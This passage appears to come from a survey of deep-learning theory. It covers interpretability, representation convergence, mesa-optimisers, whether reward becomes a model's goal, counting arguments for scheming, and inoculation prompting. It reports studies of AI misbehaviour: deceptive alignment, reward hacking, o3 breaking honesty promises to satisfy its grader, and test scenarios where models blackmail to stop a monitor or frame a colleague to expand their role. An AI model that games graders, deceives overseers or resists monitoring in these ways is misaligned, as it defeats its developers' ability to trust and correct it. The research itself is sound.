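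Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's internals fractured, because the network represents one regularity, such as the symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature also disturbs others. The disorder remained when they described the activity along a different set of directions and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These checks addressed the objection that individual neurons might be the wrong units to look at and that some combination of them would reveal an orderly structure.

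This comparison does not show that SGD itself causes the disorder, because the evolved network's wiring changed along with its weights, and people had been selecting its ancestors for generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors and analysed one of the resulting skull images. Changing single weights mostly left it looking like a skull, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. The paper lists the difference between evolving a network's wiring and training a network with fixed wiring as a possible confounder.

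Wiring seems to affect how orderly the learned features are. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network and retrained its other weights with Adam, which produced partly symmetric features. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left more orderly features. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not make the features more orderly. Features were also most orderly at a particular depth, which differed between pictures. Gradient descent can therefore learn more orderly features in these small networks, but only with suitable architectures.

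Disorder does not make the SGD skull less accurate, because training covered every input it will ever receive. It could matter when someone trains the network further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used such pairs of networks and reports that the orderly ones retain an old skill better while learning a new one.

Kumar and colleagues also expect disorder to hurt large models where training data are sparse. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. These results are weak evidence because they come from one old model. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may vanish as models grow, but argue that larger models could still use separate mechanisms to compute the same sum. Checking this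 would require inspecting the models' internals.

### Whether single neurons are readable

The main obstacle to looking inside language models has been that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses many neurons for each concept and reuses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, like the one that revealed the toxic persona feature.

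In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model with weaker tools.

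On this account, a neuron often takes on related jobs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". One rater could call this a single job and another could call it two. Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure depends on such choices and on how much weak activity one counts, and advises against treating it as precise.

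*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron can still be involved in unrelated subjects at different times. One in a Llama model raises the probability of "John" when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

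Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in one model's experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model identified the passages that would make it fire with 95 per cent accuracy, when the alternatives were random text. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that combine unrelated roles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives further support for using neurons, with evidence that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features.

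Even if every neuron in a network is readable, the computation as a whole may not be, because an explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts is hard to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

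Several researchers were also unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings is understood, and that Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. The second part of the Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

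None of this contradicts Kumar and colleagues, because a model's knowledge of addition could be fractured even if its neurons were readable. For example, it could have one group of neurons for adding pencils and another for adding chickens.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the internal representations of different networks become more similar as the models become more capable, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Such convergence would suggest that the data and the task largely determine what networks learn.

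Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the evidence that larger networks represent inputs more alike depends on how one measures similarity. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities that each network gives to a set of inputs. Wide layers produce many chance correlations when there are few inputs, so larger networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

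Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by taking 1,024 images with matching texts, shuffling which text went with which image, and recomputing the whole measure, including the choice of the best layers. They repeated this to estimate how much similarity chance alone produces, and counted only similarity above that level. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction.

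The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on neighbours. For each input, this measure takes the ten inputs that each network represents as most similar to it and counts how many appear on both lists. The overlap expected by chance is about 1 per cent at any width. More capable networks are therefore more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, but there is little evidence that they are also more alike in the distances between inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) builds on this distinction with measures that separate relations from distances, both among close neighbours and across the whole dataset.

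Networks tend to agree about which inputs are neighbours, which is evidence against the idea that training produces arbitrary internals. This agreement is weaker evidence about mechanism, because two networks can group the same inputs together and then use the groups in different ways.

### Programs or blends

Furman proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches, in effect, for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. Besides modular addition, the main example is InceptionV1, an image network that Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. They traced a dog-head detector back to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and found that the network reuses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings.

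Under standard conditions, approximating every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With r = 1 and an error of 0.1, ten inputs already require around 10 billion parameters, and an image has far more than ten inputs. Networks of practical size can therefore fit images only because the functions involved have special structure. By contrast, a network can imitate any efficient circuit of simple logical steps with a manageable number of neurons. Furman infers that the structure is probably compositional, meaning that the problems break down into parts, but the bound does not establish which kind of structure it is.

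Furman presents all this as a hypothesis and concedes that clean examples are rare, that nobody has defined the relevant notion of simplicity, and that it is unclear how gradient descent could search for programs efficiently. Furman responds to the rarity of examples by pointing out that neuroscientists' methods fail to explain a microprocessor running a video game, although it certainly runs a program, so an orderly program might likewise underlie messy neurons. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because both tidy and untidy internals are compatible with it. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as a circuit.

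The opposing view, that networks only blend what they have seen, is true of all networks in one sense. By the neural tangent kernel equation, a very small training step changes the output on any input by a sum of the training errors, each weighted by its example's similarity to that input. Over all the steps, the final output is therefore the starting output plus contributions from the training examples, as Pedro Domingos emphasized in 2020. This is also true of the network that learned trigonometry, so a network can blend examples in this sense and still run an algorithm.

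The view is a stronger claim if the similarity is fixed in advance, as it nearly is in lazy training. Modular addition is evidence against that stronger claim. As raw tokens, 70 is no closer to 69 than to 3, so similarity between raw inputs helps little with an unseen pair. The network had to learn the circular arrangement of numbers that gives correct sums. The SGD skull, however, is better described as a patchwork fitted to the training pixels than as a program with a part for symmetry.

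"Function approximation" correctly describes both memorising answers and computing them by a general method, since every program computes a function. The phrase does not specify which mechanism a particular network uses, and a single network can use more than one. Midway through its training, the modular-addition network contained memorised answers and a general method at the same time. Large language models may also combine the two, in proportions that vary from task to task, but for most tasks nobody has traced the computation closely enough to know.

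## Disputes over whether a trained network pursues its loss

Training changes a network's parameters so that the loss falls. It does not follow that the finished network chooses its outputs because they give a low loss, which is a claim about the network's mechanism. People often conflate the two when they say that a large model wants to predict the next token or to get a high reward. They describe the model by its training because nobody can yet trace most of its computation.

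For example, after training, the one-neuron network computes a·ReLU(b·x), which takes two multiplications and a check for negative numbers. Neither the correct output y nor the loss appears in that calculation. The training program computes the loss separately, after the network has produced its output, and the loss affects the network only by changing a and b, so engineers can delete it when training ends without changing the network's outputs.

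A similar gap exists in reinforcement learning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red. Suppose nothing else in the mazes is red, and one programmer rewards the agent for reaching a door while another rewards it for reaching something red. Every attempt earns the same reward under both rules. If the two training runs also use the same random numbers, they compute the same gradients and end with the same parameters.

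In a new maze with blue doors and red boxes, the two agents still behave identically, although their rewards now differ. If they head for the doors, the second programmer's agent is not pursuing its reward, and if they head for the boxes, the first programmer's is not. More training in mazes with red doors cannot change this. But a network could still represent its loss or reward and select outputs accordingly. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do this.

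### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because people designed it to, but it doesn't search in this way, and neither do most image classifiers.

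A network that does search would be a second optimiser, produced by the first. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser (a coined opposite of "meta"). If the network picks the best behaviour π by its own objective, the relation between the two is

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The network's own objective O_mesa affects its training score only through its behaviour π_θ, so two objectives that lead to the same actions receive the same score. For example, a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner would score well on dirty floors in training, but might later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

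Sometimes the training environment has enough information to distinguish two objectives, but the method cannot use it. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the lamp earns the reward, not the button press. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same.

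In 2019, the clearest examples of networks that search had the search built in by hand. Some small transformers have since come closer to a learned optimiser by learning to carry out something like a step of gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. This internal step lowers the error on those examples, whereas the training loss measured the error on a new input, so the two objectives can differ. If the prompt contained wrong outputs, the step would fit those too, and the prediction would get worse.

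Nobody has shown that a large language model contains a general search for plans that serve one explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which such a search arises were very poorly understood. They conjectured that a preference for short descriptions makes it more likely, because a search procedure can replace a long list of rules, and that limits on computing time make it less likely. They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective models the training objective and satisfies it during training as a means to its own objective.

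### Whether reward becomes the goal

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, but in 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that this poorly describes the agent that training produces. In policy-gradient methods, reward only scales the parameter update, so it strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. Training strengthens a computation aimed at the reward itself only if that computation was already influencing the robot's actions.

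The two-action network from the discussion of policy gradients makes this more exact. Let A be "reason about what earns reward, then act" and B be "just do the task", with average rewards R_A and R_B. If p is the probability of A, the slope of the expected reward is

p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B).

The slope is almost zero if p is close to zero, which is Turner's point. It is also zero if the two ways of acting earn the same reward, however common A is. Real networks have no single switch of this kind, but the formula shows that a reward-seeking habit grows only if it already occurs sometimes and earns more reward than the alternatives.

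Turner also answered two arguments for the textbook view. The first is that some algorithms provably converge to the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replied that the proofs assume the agent tries every action often enough, and a real-world robot would destroy itself by doing so. The second is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching red objects.

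*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the web forum LessWrong, describes a reply by the writer gwern, who argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The reply is strongest for systems that plan, such as a game-playing program that examines possible moves and uses an estimate of reward to pick the one with the best predicted result. Turner had mainly discussed policy-gradient methods without such planning.

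A second reply is that language models are pretrained on text about rewards, graders and tests, so p does not start near zero when reinforcement learning begins. Suppose A earns 1 on average by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and B earns 0.6. At p = 0.01 the slope is about 0.004, roughly ten thousand times what it would be at p = 0.000001. Turner accepted in 2025 that the original argument had overlooked what models learn in pretraining, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before.

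Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that reliably leaves a task undone for a higher reward when finishing it would earn none. This is a stricter standard than reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way developers did not intend. A model that writes the expected test answers directly into its code is reward hacking, but it may have learned only that this is how to pass tests.

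### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave alike whenever the developers and the grader agree. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the difference in their behaviour measures how far they follow the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

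The documents describe only what each party prefers, not what AI models do, so the model cannot simply copy behavior described in them. The researchers also tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

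They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: "grader rewards completion" | Broke the promise: "grader rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

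The same trend appeared in purely stylistic choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

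This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. It counts against the claim that trained models never represent their reward process or act on it. It also counts against the idea that this kind of training automatically makes models pursue reward, since the earlier version had already been through part of the same run and was much less sensitive to those beliefs.

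The results do not meet Turner's stricter standard, because no task offered the model a choice between finishing the task and getting a higher reward signal. OpenAI notes that the study's definition does not distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward in particular, and that they carry different risks.

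### Counting arguments

If training leaves several goals possible, one way to guess which a network has is to count them. *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general form of the argument. Applied to goals, it runs:

1. Many different goals would lead a network to behave well in training.
2. The intended goal, and others close enough to it, are a tiny share of these.
3. So, unless there is a good reason to expect training to favour that share, the network probably has some other goal.

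Hubinger and colleagues used a version of this argument in 2019, saying that when the training environment cannot distinguish between many objectives, there are more ways for a mesa-optimiser to have a wrong objective than the right one. In a long report, Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. In his version, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, because almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well until training ended.

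Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this counting argument. They object mainly that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Most functions that fit a training set do about as badly as guessing on new inputs, which is the reasoning behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Yet trained networks usually generalise. The count gives the wrong answer because training is not equally likely to produce each of these functions.

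This defeats an argument that gives every goal the same weight. One reply is that the argument does not need equal weights and can count parameter settings instead of functions, as the volume hypothesis does. This explains why networks often generalise, but leaves open which goals take up the most volume in parameter space. Hubinger and colleagues had also argued that, with so many wrong objectives available, some are probably simpler than the right one.

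But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the weight given to each goal. Suppose 1,000 unintended goals fit the training data, and training halves a goal's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the intended goal takes 15 bits fewer than each of the others, the network has a 97 per cent chance of learning it. If it takes ten bits more, the chance is below one in a million. Nobody knows how to measure the description lengths of goals in a real network. A model trained on a lot of text about what people want might need few extra bits to represent the intended goal.

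Another reply is that engineers solved overfitting by spending decades finding methods that avoid it. Before they did, counting functions would have been a fair warning, and on this view alignment is still at that earlier stage. The reply has some support, since engineers designed convolutional networks for images. But even plain fully connected networks, which nobody designed for images, do much better on them than guessing.

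Carlsmith also offered a looser version, which treats the variety of possible goals only as a reason not to dismiss scheming. That version survives the objection, but it is too vague to support a high probability of scheming. The CoinRun agent did learn an unintended rule that fitted its training, as the first premise allows. But moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, even though countless other rules would still have fitted those levels. Training favoured a few simple rules, and counting all the possible rules would not have predicted which ones.

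### The comparison with evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that modern AI systems are "grown" rather than crafted. Engineers write the training program and collect the data, but they do not choose the billions of parameters and cannot tell from them what goals a model will pursue. This description of current practice is largely right, since researchers have traced only a few of the mechanisms in large models.

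Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex. These wants served reproduction well enough in the environment where they evolved. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and reliable contraception, which satisfy the wants without providing energy or producing children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI trained by gradient descent to acquire similarly indirect wants, which will diverge from its developers' intentions once it has new options. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, objects that this is an extended metaphor without clear premises or a testable theory.

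Quintin Pope, who had criticised earlier versions of the comparison in 2023, argued that it matches the wrong processes. Evolution shaped genes rather than the connections in anyone's brain. The genes set up a brain with learning rules and built-in rewards, and the brain then learned from experience. On Pope's account, gradient descent is more like the learning within one lifetime. A modern person's love of ice cream is then the expected result of training, because that person's brain rewarded ice cream while it was learning, and not a case of training in one environment and failure in another.

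Rough numbers support part of this objection. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues had noted this difference themselves, adding that early humans could not learn from their senses that genes exist, so a desire to spread them would have needed an inborn model of DNA. A language model, by contrast, trains on text that constantly describes what people want.

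The comparison establishes only that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that pursue another. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more for it, calling it an "evocative analogy" that would not survive intense scrutiny. Turner used the same example to argue against the belief that training for reward must produce reward-seekers.

Pope's preferred comparison, with human brains that learn from reward, leads to a similar conclusion. People mostly come to care about friends, food and projects, though some also seek the reward itself, for example through drugs. We can't tell from either comparison how far a network's aims will be from the intended ones, because that depends on the training method and data, which researchers can vary in experiments.

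### Rewarding the same behaviour under different instructions

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests and found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated situations, a case of the emergent misalignment described earlier. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, they also found that an instruction presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training largely prevented this broader misalignment, although the model still learned to hack. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

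The simplest demonstrations of inoculation prompting use fine-tuning on written examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in Spanish and capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English if that line was absent, often still in capitals. Similarly, adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by three narrow datasets, while the models kept the narrow behaviour.

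Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same effect in four other settings. In one, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned ambiance had a high score, and the test data reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the false pattern would have caused. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

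Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. For a model that chooses between two answers, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a Spanish answer has probability 0.01, the slope is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the slope is 0.05, so training puts about a twentieth as much pressure on the model to change its general habits.

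Some evidence fits this explanation. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues compared, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction produced any reward hacking before training, yet inoculation still worked, so the explanation is probably incomplete. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed instruction that is later removed. That cannot be the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions were much less effective.

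Jose and Stastny tested the technique with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Some runs added an instruction to the prompt, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case," but kept the same problems and reward. They then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two other scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that monitors it, and in the other it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

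Without the added instruction, models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned, with overall scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. When the instruction was added, models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models without any protection, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A model's answers about a behaviour therefore did not predict how training on that behaviour would generalise. Documents that linked reward hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, worked as intended. Jose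 and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one learned in pretraining.

Other tests of inoculation are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. The models learned to hack reliably, but in the standard setting the most misaligned runs averaged only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent misaligned behaviour. Jose and Stastny report that the institute's study found no measurable benefit from inoculation. A benefit would have been hard to detect, though, because there was so little misalignment to prevent and the error bars were wide.

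Results also differ on whether inoculation stops the hacking itself once the instruction is removed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two small models hacked in nearly every attempt with the instruction and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked in 23 to 45 per cent of attempts, depending on the prompt, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without inoculation and tested under its training prompt. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

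The misalignment may also remain hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models which passed standard tests became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but persisted when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Diluting harmful data had a similar result. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under ordinary prompts, but 22.3 per cent of the time when asked to format its answer as code.

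These experiments favour the view, shared by Hubinger and Turner, that reward alone does not determine what a network learns to pursue. Models rewarded for the same hacks behaved differently in other situations, depending on a sentence in the training prompt. The results fit Turner's account of reward particularly well, because the instruction changes which computations produce the hack and so which ones training strengthens. They also support Belrose and Pope's objection to unweighted counting, since what the model had already learned about reward hacking strongly affected how it generalised.

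These studies do not rule out reward-seeking. Inoculation changes how a model generalises from what it learns, and none of the studies followed a model through a reinforcement-learning run as long as o3's, where sensitivity to the grader was still rising. They also do not resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's general worry, because developers found out how each model had generalised only by testing it.

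In the arguments about mesa-optimisers, reward and counting, all sides mostly assume that a trained network has one goal and disagree about which it is. Conditional misalignment challenges this assumption, because a model that is helpful under one prompt and malicious under another that differs only in format may have no single goal. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and limit their claims to the tasks they tested.
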